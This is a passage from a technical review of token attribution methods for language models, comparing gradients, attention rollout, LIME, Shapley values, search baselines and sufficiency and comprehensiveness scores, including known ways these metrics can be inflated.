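The gradient norm has no sign, so a token that counts against the prediction can rank as high as one that supports it. Gradient times embedding is signed and estimates how far $F$ would fall if the token's vector were set to zero, assuming $F$ is linear. When $F$ is not linear, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so both scores are zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower $F$ from 1 to 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to gradient scores for language models.

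Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the score is 2 × .5 = 1, the correct change. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Vafa and colleagues used 100 steps for GPT-2 and 50 for translation. With a single step and a reference of zero, the method reduces to gradient times embedding, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes.

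Integrated gradients needs a reference vector, which is hard to choose for sequence models. Hase and colleagues used BERT's mask token, while Zhao and Shan used zero vectors. Models like GPT-2 have no mask token, and zero vectors are out-of-distribution inputs for them, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out. Word dropout doesn't solve this, because it leaves the tokens' vectors unchanged. Integrated gradients is at a disadvantage on the fine-tuned GPT-2 because it scores tokens along a path of inputs the model was not trained on, while the test removes tokens in a way the model has learned to handle.

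Small differences in implementation can also make a baseline look weak. Vafa and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient vector. Hase and colleagues summed the vector's components, so positive and negative ones cancel out, and got a sufficiency score of 59.4 points on SNLI, compared with 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used the length on a film-review classifier, where the gradient ranking scored .108, clearly better than the .212 of a random ranking. The models and data differ, so the contrast proves little, but the name "vanilla gradient" evidently covers more than one method.

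### Attention scores

Last-layer attention takes the weights that the final position gives to each earlier position and averages them over the heads of the top layer. Averaged attention does the same over all layers and heads. Both attribute the weight on a position to the token there, although by the upper layers each position also holds information from earlier tokens.

Attention rollout is meant to correct this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Suppose that in the second of two layers, position 3 gives a weight of .7 to position 2 and .3 to position 1. In the first layer, position 2 gives .8 to token 1 and .2 to itself. Last-layer attention ranks token 2 first. Rollout gives token 1 a score of .3 + .7 × .8 = .86 and token 2 a score of .7 × .2 = .14, so the order reverses. (The full method also adds a term for the residual connections, which carry each position's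 own vector forward.) In a left-to-right model, each multiplication can move weight only towards the start of the text, and weight that reaches the first token stays there. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, which may be why rollout performed poorly on it, with rationales of 36.9 tokens in prompts of about 40.

Neither correction accounts for the size of the vectors that attention mixes, even though a large weight on a small vector contributes little. ALTI, described in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), also accounts for residual connections and layer normalization. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, considers attention a partial attribution at best, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that attention scores do not directly measure causal influence. Yet plain averaged attention produced the shortest rationales of the six baselines on GPT-2, so theoretical weaknesses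 are a poor reason to leave a baseline out.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs only the model's outputs. The version Hase and colleagues used hides a random number of randomly chosen tokens, records the probability of the original prediction, and repeats this about a thousand times. It then fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to samples that resemble the complete input. Each token's score is the fixed amount its presence adds in the linear model.

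A Shapley value averages a token's contribution over groups of other tokens. If $v(S)$ is the probability of the prediction given the tokens in $S$, token $i$ in a context of $N$ tokens has the value

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{k}} \sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| = k}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

In the four-token example, adding token b to zero, one, two and three other tokens raises the probability by an average of .10, .25, .33 and .44, respectively. The Shapley value of b is the mean of these four numbers, .28. The values for c, a and d are .275, .208 and .037. Adding tokens from highest to lowest value gives bc after two steps, which is the smallest sufficient subset and the one greedy rationalization misses. The Shapley value of b includes its large gains when c is present.

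Exact Shapley values are little help in practice because they require the model's output on every subset of tokens, about a trillion subsets for 40 tokens, and anyone who has all those outputs can look up the smallest sufficient subset directly. SHAP and similar methods rely on samples or approximations instead. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes an exact calculation feasible by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which finds the passages most similar to the text so far and takes a vote among the tokens that follow them. Testers can still use the resulting ranking as a baseline, but the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour predictor.

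### From a ranking to a subset

Suppose an attribution method ranks the tokens in the four-token example in the order b, d, a, c. Its first choice is correct because b is in the optimal rationale. If the tester adds tokens in this order until the model recovers its original prediction, the probabilities are .20, .25, .47 and .90, so the rationale is the whole context, twice the optimal length. Under this rule, one necessary token near the bottom of the ranking is enough to make the rationale very long. The rule favours greedy rationalization, which rescores the remaining candidates after each addition and can still choose a token that scored low earlier.

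A baseline can rank the first token well and still need many tokens to reach a sufficient subset. In the translation experiment of Vafa and colleagues, the first source token from averaged attention matched a human word alignment 66 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for greedy rationalization, but the attention rationales were more than twice as long.

Cutting every ranking at the same fixed length avoids this penalty. At length 2, the example ranking gives bd, with a probability of .25, and greedy rationalization gives ab, with a probability of .45. Each contains half of the optimal subset, but neither is sufficient. At length 4, every method's subset is sufficient. Comparing methods at a fixed length therefore shows differences in probability but little about how many tokens each method needs for sufficiency. Hase and colleagues rely less on any one length by averaging results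 over four lengths, from 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. They also let a ranking stop early if its remaining scores are negative, but only methods with signed scores can use this option.

A matched length comes from one of the methods being compared. If the tester cuts every ranking to three tokens, the length of greedy rationalization's result, greedy rationalization succeeds with abc (.85) and the example ranking fails with abd (.47). But three tokens is the length at which greedy rationalization first succeeds, so the comparison favors it. Zhao and Shan acknowledge this bias in their rerun with matched lengths. Matching is appropriate, however, for a random control. Sun gives random selections the same average number of tokens as the explanations they are compared with, so length alone cannot account for a difference.

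### The same pruning for every method

A deletion pass removes much of the penalty for a badly placed token. Starting from abcd, the tester can drop a (.78) and then d (.80), but cannot then drop either b or c. The table shows the result of each step for three orders.

| Order of adding tokens | First two tokens | First sufficient subset | After a deletion pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, d, a, c (example ranking) | bd, .25 | abcd | bc |
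| a, b, c (greedy rationalization) | ab, .45 | abc | bc |
| b, c, a, d (Shapley values) | bc, .80 | bc | bc |

A fair test applies the same pruning to every method. The example ranking ties with greedy rationalization if the tester prunes both rationales, but looks twice as bad if the tester prunes only the greedy one. Vafa and colleagues treated all seven methods equally by pruning none of them, but some of the gap between greedy rationalization and averaged attention may consist of tokens that a few deletions would have removed.

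Pruning can also hide real differences. Rationales from gradient times embedding averaged 38.0 tokens on prompts of about 40, so pruning them is almost the same as running a deletion search on the entire prompt, and the gradients would have little effect on the result. Testers can check for this by pruning the complete context in random order. If a pruned ranking does no better than this control, the reduction in length comes from the deletion pass and not from the ranking. Reporting lengths both before and after pruning is therefore useful. The runs used for pruning should count too, since one sweep over 38 tokens takes 38 runs on nearly complete prompts.

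### Search baselines

An attribution method should at least beat a random ranking. Zhao and Shan tested seven methods on three text-generation datasets, averaging the results over six language models. On a softened version of the sufficiency score, the methods did worse than a random ranking in 13 of the 21 combinations of method and dataset. Only integrated gradients beat the random ranking on all three datasets.

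Random controls can also show how much of a gain doesn't depend on which tokens were chosen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps to predict a model's answers to altered inputs. In one test, showing the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest improved accuracy by 16.9 points. Showing a random sentence improved it by 4.5 points, so about a quarter of the 16.9-point gain came from showing any sentence.

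Random search is a much stronger baseline than a random ranking because it draws many subsets and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues compared it with other methods on six text classification datasets, using 500 test examples from each and BERT models trained with ten random seeds. They limited every method to about 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model. The table gives sufficiency scores, in percentage points, for ordinary models on five of the datasets. Lower scores are better.

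| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | FEVER | MultiRC | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 20.8 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Gradient search | 17.6 | 5.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −10.6 |
| Taylor search | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 | −4.6 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −5.2 | −16.1 |
| Ordered search | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.3 | −6.4 | −16.8 |
| Random search | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −7.4 | −17.1 |
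| Parallel local search | −1.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −10.2 | −20.8 |

Gradient search adjusts a continuous score for each token by gradient descent and samples subsets from the scores. Taylor search uses gradients to predict which swap of two tokens will help most. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget to run LIME, then tests subsets in an order based on LIME's scores. None of the three did better than random search, which draws subsets at random. Across the ordinary models and the models trained on reduced inputs, random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, and only parallel local search consistently beat random search.

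Part of the explanation is that some of these problems are small. An SNLI text has about 24 tokens, so keeping 5 per cent, rounded up, means choosing two. There are only 276 such pairs, and a thousand draws can cover nearly all of them. This cannot explain the result on Evidence Inference, whose documents average 482 tokens. Many different subsets of a long document may work almost equally well, so a search may not need to find a particular one. The search methods also had an advantage because they optimised the same score that Hase and colleagues reported.

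### What counts as equal compute

The budget of 1,000 passes gave the search methods four times as many passes as LIME, because they had 1,000 for each of the four lengths. LIME has the advantage that one ranking serves every length, so it used 996 passes to produce the ranking and four to score it at the four lengths. When Hase and colleagues reran the comparison with 250 passes per length, search methods won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8. LIME did best on comprehensiveness, the drop in probability when the selected tokens are removed.

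The length of the smallest sufficient subset is unknown in advance, so a search at fixed lengths has to try several. The budget should cover all of them, along with the sufficiency checks and any pruning. Comparisons also tend to leave tuning out of the budget. Hase and colleagues tuned several of their search methods on held-out examples but ran LIME with its default settings. Random search has almost nothing to tune, so the difference in tuning probably doesn't explain its lead over LIME.

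Methods that use the same number of passes can still require different amounts of computation. On the longest documents, generating 500 explanations took LIME 2.5 hours, random search 5 hours and integrated gradients 11 hours. The difference is larger for sequence models that process only the tokens in a subset, because a pass over six tokens takes far less computation than a pass over the full context. The number of tokens processed, or the running time on the same hardware, would be a better measure of computation.

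By this measure, greedy rationalization on GPT-2 used more compute than most of the baselines. The attention baselines need one pass over the prompt and a few sufficiency checks, while a greedy search on the prompts about countries and capitals processes nearly 1,000 tokens. Integrated gradients is the exception. Its 100 steps on a 40-token prompt process 4,000 tokens forward and 4,000 backward, yet its rationales were still four times as long as the greedy ones.

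Vafa and colleagues included no random or local search among their baselines. Their results show that greedy rationalization beats gradient and attention rankings, but not that it beats a simple search using the same amount of computation. A random search's success would depend on how many tokens the prediction needs. Processing about 1,000 tokens is enough to test 143 random subsets of size seven. Suppose a 40-token prompt needs its last token and two others, such as "Japan" and "capital", and that extra tokens do no harm. About 2 per cent of the seven-token subsets that include the last token would be sufficient, so 143 draws from these subsets would find one about 95 per cent of the time, and a deletion pass would cut it to three tokens. If the prediction needs four tokens besides the last, the chance falls below 3 per cent.

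Greedy rationales were already close to the optimum on the prompts where it is known. A search baseline would be much more informative on the narrative passages, where nobody knows the optimum.

### Comparing methods with different aims

Greedy rationalization searches directly for short sufficient subsets and attention weights don't, so some would call it unfair to compare the two on length. The main argument for doing so anyway is that people who want a short sufficient subset need to know which method produces one, whatever its designers intended. Zhou and Shah go further and ask why anyone who accepts a score as a measure of quality should use a method that doesn't optimise it. Their beam search outperformed LIME on the scores it optimises, and took less time.

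One objection to such comparisons is that the winner is predictable. Zhou and Shah give the example of a method that scores each token by how far the probability falls when that token alone is removed. If a test measures how often removing the top-ranked token changes a two-class model's prediction, no other ranking can score higher, because the test measures the same effect that the method uses to rank tokens. An optimiser may also exploit quirks of the score or the model, and its advantage may disappear on any other test.

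Zhou and Shah looked for signs that their search's word rankings were built on coincidences, using a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. They first used a measure the search had not optimised, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips. The share was 25.2 per cent for the search and 28.1 per cent for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings, reasoning that a ranking built on coincidences would collapse. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but were still the best under heavy noise. These results are reassuring, although they come from one model and sentences of about 19 words.

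Comparing rationale lengths can also unfairly penalize attribution methods when a text repeats a clue. If a text mentions Japan twice and either mention is enough to predict "Tokyo", the smallest sufficient subset includes only one. A good attribution method should credit both, so both will rank near the top and its rationale will contain a redundant token. A deletion pass removes the extra token, which is another reason to prune every method's rationale.

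The comparison is fair when the claim is about rationale length and the baselines include other methods that optimise for it. A claim that greedy rationales are more faithful than attention rankings needs a test that neither method optimises for.

### Newer baselines for decoder models

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs so that the total stays constant. AttnLRP (2024) adapted the rules to attention layers. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues found in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier versions gave no share to the encoding of token positions, so part of the total was lost. Their method, PA-LRP, adds the positional share to each token's score and needs about as much computation as one backward pass.

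One evaluation compared a method with AttnLRP by masking or revealing tokens in order of relevance. On next-token prediction with Llama 3 8B, the method scored .562 on the main measure, AttnLRP scored .559, and a variant of the method that used only the positional shares scored .557. The test barely separates these three very different rankings. The gain over AttnLRP was larger on multiple-choice questions, where the score rose from .365 to .377. AttnLRP was the only outside baseline, so these results don't show how either method compares with a random ranking or a search.

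HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines three measurements for decoder models:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

The factor $M_i$ measures how much flows through attention from token $i$ to the predicted position, accounting for the size of the mixed vectors. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the log-probability, which can be large even where the gradient is zero, and $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are hyperparameters. Since $I_i$ requires a separate run of the model for every token, HETA needs far more computation than PA-LRP on a long context. Masking one token at a time also gives little credit to a clue that occurs twice.

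Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA outperformed nine other methods, including integrated gradients, attention rollout and ReAGent. One of their comparisons scores methods by the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text. By their definition, HETA's score cannot exceed 1, but they report values from 4.25 to 5.10, so the published numbers must be on some other scale. Their baselines do not include random search, local search or greedy rationalization.

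New rankings that take little compute could be more useful for guiding a search than as alternatives to it. For example, a greedy search could test only the 20 tokens that PA-LRP ranks highest. The results of ordered search suggest some caution. When guided by LIME, it did no better than random search on any of the five datasets with ordinary models, though it did better on three of the five with models trained on reduced inputs. A ranking has to be good enough to justify the computation it takes away from the search, which is easier for a method that needs one backward pass than for one that needs 250 runs.

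## Scoring rationales by sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Evaluations of attribution methods usually measure how far a model's confidence falls when it receives only the top-ranked tokens (sufficiency) or only the remaining ones (comprehensiveness), rather than how many tokens it needs to keep its prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave these two scores their standard form in a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The scores are easy to compute for any method, but a rationale with good scores may be far from the smallest sufficient subset.

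### Two drops in probability

Let $S$ be the rationale for the token $y_t$, and let $\bar S$ be the rest of the context. For a sequence model, the scores are

$$\text{suff}(S) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid y_S), \qquad \text{comp}(S) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid y_{\bar S}).$$

A low sufficiency score means the rationale supports the prediction almost as strongly as the full context. A high comprehensiveness score means the prediction loses most of its support without the rationale. Either score can be negative. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, sufficiency is negative because the words "the greatest family-oriented" make a classifier more confident that a film review is positive than the whole review does. Both scores depend on the removal rule, and out-of-distribution inputs can distort them.

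To score a ranking, DeYoung and colleagues take the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ set to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. They also average over several cut-offs. If $m(x)_j$ is a classifier's probability for the predicted class $j$, and $r_k$ is the set of tokens up to the $k$-th of $|B|$ cut-offs, the average comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big].$$

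The cut-offs are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Average sufficiency has the same form, with $r_k$ alone as the input. This average is called AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve.

An AOPC score means little without a control. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, rankings from attention did no better than random rankings. Both had an average sufficiency of .122, which would look good on its own.

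### Longer rationales score better

The rationales that Vafa and colleagues compared are all sufficient, so the methods have to be ranked by rationale length rather than by the sufficiency constraint. Their sufficiency scores differ, but among sufficient subsets the score measures only how much of the original confidence remains, which is not part of the objective.

Ranking by the scores gives a different result, as the four-token example shows.

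| Tokens kept | Sufficient? | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bc | yes | .10 | .48 |
| abc | yes | .05 | .75 |
| abcd | yes | .00 | .80 |
| ab | no | .45 | .65 |

The smallest sufficient subset is bc. The longer rationale abc scores better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even though the model does not need token a. The full context scores better still, but it does not show which tokens the model needs.

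Comparing only rationales of equal length solves the problem for sufficiency but not for comprehensiveness. The subset ab is as long as bc and has higher comprehensiveness, .65 against .48, although it isn't sufficient. Removing bc leaves token a, which by itself gives the output a probability of .40, while removing ab leaves c and d, which give it .25. Comprehensiveness measures how little support remains in the rest of the context, and a smallest sufficient subset can leave a lot of it there. When a text repeats a clue, such as a second mention of Japan, removing the mention in the smallest subset may not change the output's probability much, so the comprehensiveness score would be near zero.

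This result is reasonable if the goal is to find all the evidence for a prediction. An auditor checking whether a model used a forbidden feature anywhere would want both mentions. But if the goal is to find the smallest sufficient subset, low comprehensiveness should not count against a method.

Sun uses a version of sufficiency that comes much closer to the objective. It records only whether the top $k$ tokens preserve the prediction, and averages this over $k$. In the four-token example, the ranking (b, c, a, d) preserves the prediction at three of the four lengths, (a, b, c, d) at two, and (b, d, a, c) at one. If a ranking first becomes sufficient at $m$ tokens in a context of $N$ and stays sufficient, the average is $(N-m+1)/N$, so for a given context, ranking methods by this score is the same as ranking them by rationale length.

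### Normalised and soft scores

A drop of .10 is small for a prediction that started at .90 and large for one that started at .15. Normalised scores, which Carton and colleagues proposed in 2020, divide by the drop that results from removing everything. Let $D$ be the full-context probability minus the probability on an input of zero vectors. If $D$ is positive, the formulas that Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give simplify to

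$$\text{NS}(S) = 1 - \frac{\max(0, \text{suff}(S))}{D}, \qquad \text{NC}(S) = \frac{\max(0, \text{comp}(S))}{D}.$$

Higher is better for both normalised scores. If we treat the empty context of the four-token example as the zero input, $D$ is .80. The optimum bc scores .88 on normalised sufficiency and .60 on normalised comprehensiveness, and abc scores .94 on both. All rationales for one prediction share the same $D$, so normalising cannot reverse the ranking of abc above bc. But it changes averages over many predictions, and makes them unstable if the model is nearly as confident on an empty input as on the full one.

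Zhao and Aletras also object that the scores treat all selected tokens alike, so two attribution methods that pick the same top tokens get the same score even if they rank those tokens differently. Their soft scores use the importance values themselves. Soft sufficiency keeps each component of token $i$'s vector with probability $a_i$, the token's importance, and sets it to zero otherwise. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each component with probability $1-a_i$. A token with an importance of .8 keeps about 80 per cent of its vector under soft sufficiency and about 20 per cent under soft comprehensiveness.

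Nobody knows the true importance of the tokens, so Zhao and Aletras judged the scores by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a score ranks a real attribution method above random importance values. They used five attribution methods and four classification datasets.

| Score | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | .394 | .529 |
| Normalised sufficiency | .349 | .462 |

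The soft versions are clearly better, but only soft comprehensiveness beats the .5 that a coin toss would get. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, since they count as failures and the cut-off at zero makes them more likely. The attribution methods may also often be no better than random. Diagnosticity cannot separate a bad score from bad explanations, because it rests on the assumption that the real method's explanations are better than random ones.

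Soft scores add nothing when a rationale is treated only as a set of tokens. Tokens in the rationale have an importance of 1 and all others have 0, so the soft scores equal the hard scores computed by replacing removed tokens with zero vectors.

### Generated text

For a classifier with two or three classes, the probability of the predicted class changes gradually as the tester removes words. Zhao and Shan found that this is not true of language models. The probability of one specific token among tens of thousands often falls almost to zero whichever tokens the tester removes, so the drop is close to the original probability for good and bad explanations alike.

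They therefore compare the whole predicted distribution before and after. If $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, their Hellinger distance is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{v}\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance between the model's predictions on the full input and on zero vectors, $\Delta_{keep}$ the distance after softly keeping the important tokens, and $\Delta_{drop}$ the distance after softly removing them. The soft scores become

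$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{keep})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{drop}}{\Delta_0}.$$

The Hellinger distance is also affected by changes that are irrelevant to the objective. Suppose the full context gives "Tokyo" a probability of .6 and "Kyoto" .4, and a rationale gives "Tokyo" .6 and "Osaka" .4. The rationale is sufficient and the probability of "Tokyo" does not drop, but the Hellinger distance is .63, as large as the distance between the full and the empty context in the four-token example. Conversely, if there are two possible outputs and the probability of the top one falls from .51 to .49, the top prediction changes but the distance is only .014. The Hellinger scores are closer to the stricter, distribution-preserving kind of sufficiency than to the constraint of Vafa and colleagues.

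Zhao and Shan used these scores to compare ReAGent with seven other methods on three GPT and three OPT models. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio between each score and the score of random importance values, averaged over the six models. Zero means no better than random. The prompts come from the word-pair dataset of Vafa and colleagues, from a set of questions about short stories, and from Wikipedia biographies.

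| Prompts | Soft-NC, ReAGent | Soft-NC, best other method | Soft-NS, ReAGent | Soft-NS, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| Story questions | 4.50 | 2.16 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Biographies | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

ReAGent leads in every column, and when Zhao and Shan averaged over prompts instead, it lost only one of twelve comparisons. The size of its lead is harder to trust because its score varies widely with its settings. In seven runs they report with different settings, using the smallest GPT-2 model on the word-pair prompts, its Soft-NC ranged from 1.48 to 4.01, and the main comparison uses the 4.01. Three of the seven runs scored below all three gradient methods, which ranged from 1.79 to 1.87.

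The value of 5.40 is also suspicious. If the logarithms are natural, ReAGent's score was about 220 times that of the random values. This is hard to explain unless removal according to the random values barely changed the model's output, perhaps because it removed very little.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify this as a general flaw in the soft scores. The importance values determine how much of the input is kept, so a method with higher values on average keeps more of it and can score better for that reason alone. A method that gives every token an importance of 1 keeps the whole input for Soft-NS and removes all of it for Soft-NC, so it scores 1 on both without distinguishing between tokens. The full context wins on the hard scores because of the same flaw.

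Their correction raises every importance value to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the values average a fixed $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, values of .9, .6 and .3 average .60, and raising them to the power $\alpha = 2$ gives .81, .36 and .09, which average .42. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the input. Huang and Chan compute the scores for a range of $\pi$ and summarise them by the area under the curve. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness score, but no method dominated on sufficiency. For finding a short rationale, the sufficiency score at small $\pi$ is the informative part of the curve, because there a method has to preserve the prediction with little of the input. The area under the curve also includes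 scores at values of $\pi$ where most of the text is kept.

Comprehensiveness is also harder to interpret when the model has memorised relevant knowledge. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that, on biographies, removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method because the models could write plausible text from memory. A weak effect may therefore mean that the model did not need the context, rather than that the method picked the wrong sentences.

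### Searching for the best scores

Zhou and Shah see little reason to use a method that doesn't optimise the score used to judge it, so they search directly for the ranking with the best scores. The search is feasible because both averages depend only on the order of the tokens and are sums with one term for each length. A program can therefore build the ranking from the top and compare partial sums as it goes.

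Their beam search maximises average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency. For a single subset, the full-context probability cancels out of this difference and leaves

$$\text{comp}(S) - \text{suff}(S) = p(y_t \mid y_S) - p(y_t \mid y_{\bar S}),$$

so the search looks for tokens that support the prediction much better than the remaining tokens do. It tries each token in first place, keeps the $B$ best partial rankings, tries each remaining token in second place, and so on until every token has a rank.

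With $B = 1$, the search succeeds on the four-token example where greedy rationalization fails. Token a gives .40 alone, but the other three tokens give .78 without it, a difference of −.38. Token b ranks first because its difference, .20 − .46 = −.26, is the highest of the four. Token c comes next because b and c together give .80, while the remaining tokens give only .42. These two tokens are the smallest sufficient subset. Comparing each subset with its complement gives the search some of the information that backward selection gets from nearly complete contexts. The ranking does not show where to stop, so a tester would still have to add tokens until the prediction returns.

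Zhou and Shah tested the search on film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, averaging over all lengths.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $B = 100$ | .740 | .020 |
| Beam search, $B = 1$ | .717 | .020 |
| LIME | .682 | .033 |
| SHAP | .612 | .034 |
| Integrated gradients | .525 | .044 |
| Random ranking | .218 | .212 |

The search with $B = 1$ took 0.38 seconds per review, while LIME took 4.75. Even with $B = 100$, the search took slightly less time than LIME, so running time is no reason to prefer LIME on texts this short.

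A better reason would be Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it. The search did well when Zhou and Shah added noise to its rankings or counted the deletions needed to change a prediction, but other results were less favourable. For example, the correlation between a word's importance and the effect of deleting it alone was .438 for the search and .527 for LIME.

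They also built datasets in which they knew what the model had to use, by assigning labels at random and inserting text that revealed the label, so that only the insertions were informative. When the insertion was a single word, both the search and LIME ranked it first every time. When it was a sentence, the search's top-ranked words included an average of 67 per cent of the inserted words, compared with 72 per cent for LIME. When only one of the two classes received an inserted sentence, the search did better than LIME, with 92 per cent against 84. In these tests, optimising the scores therefore made the search neither much worse nor reliably better than LIME at finding what the model used.

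### Inflating the scores by changing the model

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion by manipulating the model instead of the explanation. They wrap a classifier in a second network that recognises what kind of input it has received:

1. If the input is a complete text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier.
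2. If the input looks like a rationale for some label, the wrapper outputs that label with a confidence of 1.
3. If the input looks like a text without its rationale, the wrapper gives the label a confidence of 0.

The recogniser works because texts with most words missing, or with only the important words missing, look different from complete ones. On complete texts, the wrapped model makes essentially the same predictions as before, with the same explanations. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores of rationales that contain the top 10 per cent of tokens.

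| Rationales | Film reviews, original → wrapped | BoolQ, original → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .18 → .89 | .05 → .59 |
| Integrated gradients | .26 → .83 | .03 → .73 |
| LIME | .38 → .82 | .09 → .73 |
| Random tokens | .01 → .65 | .01 → .65 |

Random tokens scored better in the wrapped model than any real method did in the original model. Sufficiency improved much less on film reviews, by .05 on average, because the original classifier was already about 86 per cent confident when it saw only the rationale.

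This doesn't contradict Zhou and Shah, who kept the model fixed and changed only the ranking. Hsia and colleagues' attack requires control over the model, so it mainly undermines claims that one model is more explainable than another, especially if a model's developer also reports its scores. The wrapper would also defeat the smallest-subset objective. It returns the original label for any rationale it detects, so a random tenth of the text would count as sufficient. Ordinary models contain no such wrapper, but their training doesn't prevent them from treating fragments differently from complete texts.

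Hsia and colleagues also game EVAL-X, which scores rationales with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. An extractor can encode the label in its choice of tokens, for example by selecting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The evaluator learns this code and predicts the label perfectly from a rationale that contains no evidence for that label.

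### Comparing scores between models

Scores can fail to be comparable between models even when the models are not built to game the metrics. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with functions of four binary inputs that are all 1. The table gives the highest average drop that any order of removal can produce, which is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest, which is the best possible sufficiency.

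| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | .50 | .75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | .35 | .90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$ | .325 | .60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$ | .65 | .925 |

The second model relies mostly on one input, so a perfect explanation of it scores better than a perfect explanation of the first. In the last two rows, the worst possible ranking for the AND model has a comprehensiveness of .65, which is higher than the .60 for the best possible ranking for the OR model.

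Real classifiers differ as well. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit was around .3 for one RoBERTa model and .8 for one BERT model, so a comprehensiveness of .25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Like the approximation ratio for length, this compares a score with the best one possible for that model and input. Finding the exact limits means trying all $N!$ orders of $N$ tokens, which is practical up to about 12 tokens. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues adapt the beam search of Zhou and Shah, which takes about $BN^2$ model runs with a beam of size $B$. With a beam of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute on one GPU. Models trained on one news dataset needed a beam of 1,000, possibly because some words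 affect those models only in combination.

Across twelve classifiers and five datasets, normalising often changed which model had the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model. Rank correlations before and after normalising were between .81 and .99 for methods, but as low as .25 for models. Comparisons of methods on one model can therefore skip normalising and the extra computation it requires. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. That study found a 17-point gap between ordinary SNLI models and models trained on reduced inputs, part of which may come from differences in the models' score limits.

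The choice between hard and soft scores can also change the result of a comparison between models. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) divided each score by the score of a random ranking. On French tasks, a French RoBERTa model scored much higher than its multilingual counterpart on hard comprehensiveness (1.51 versus 1.06), but both scored 1.10 on soft comprehensiveness.

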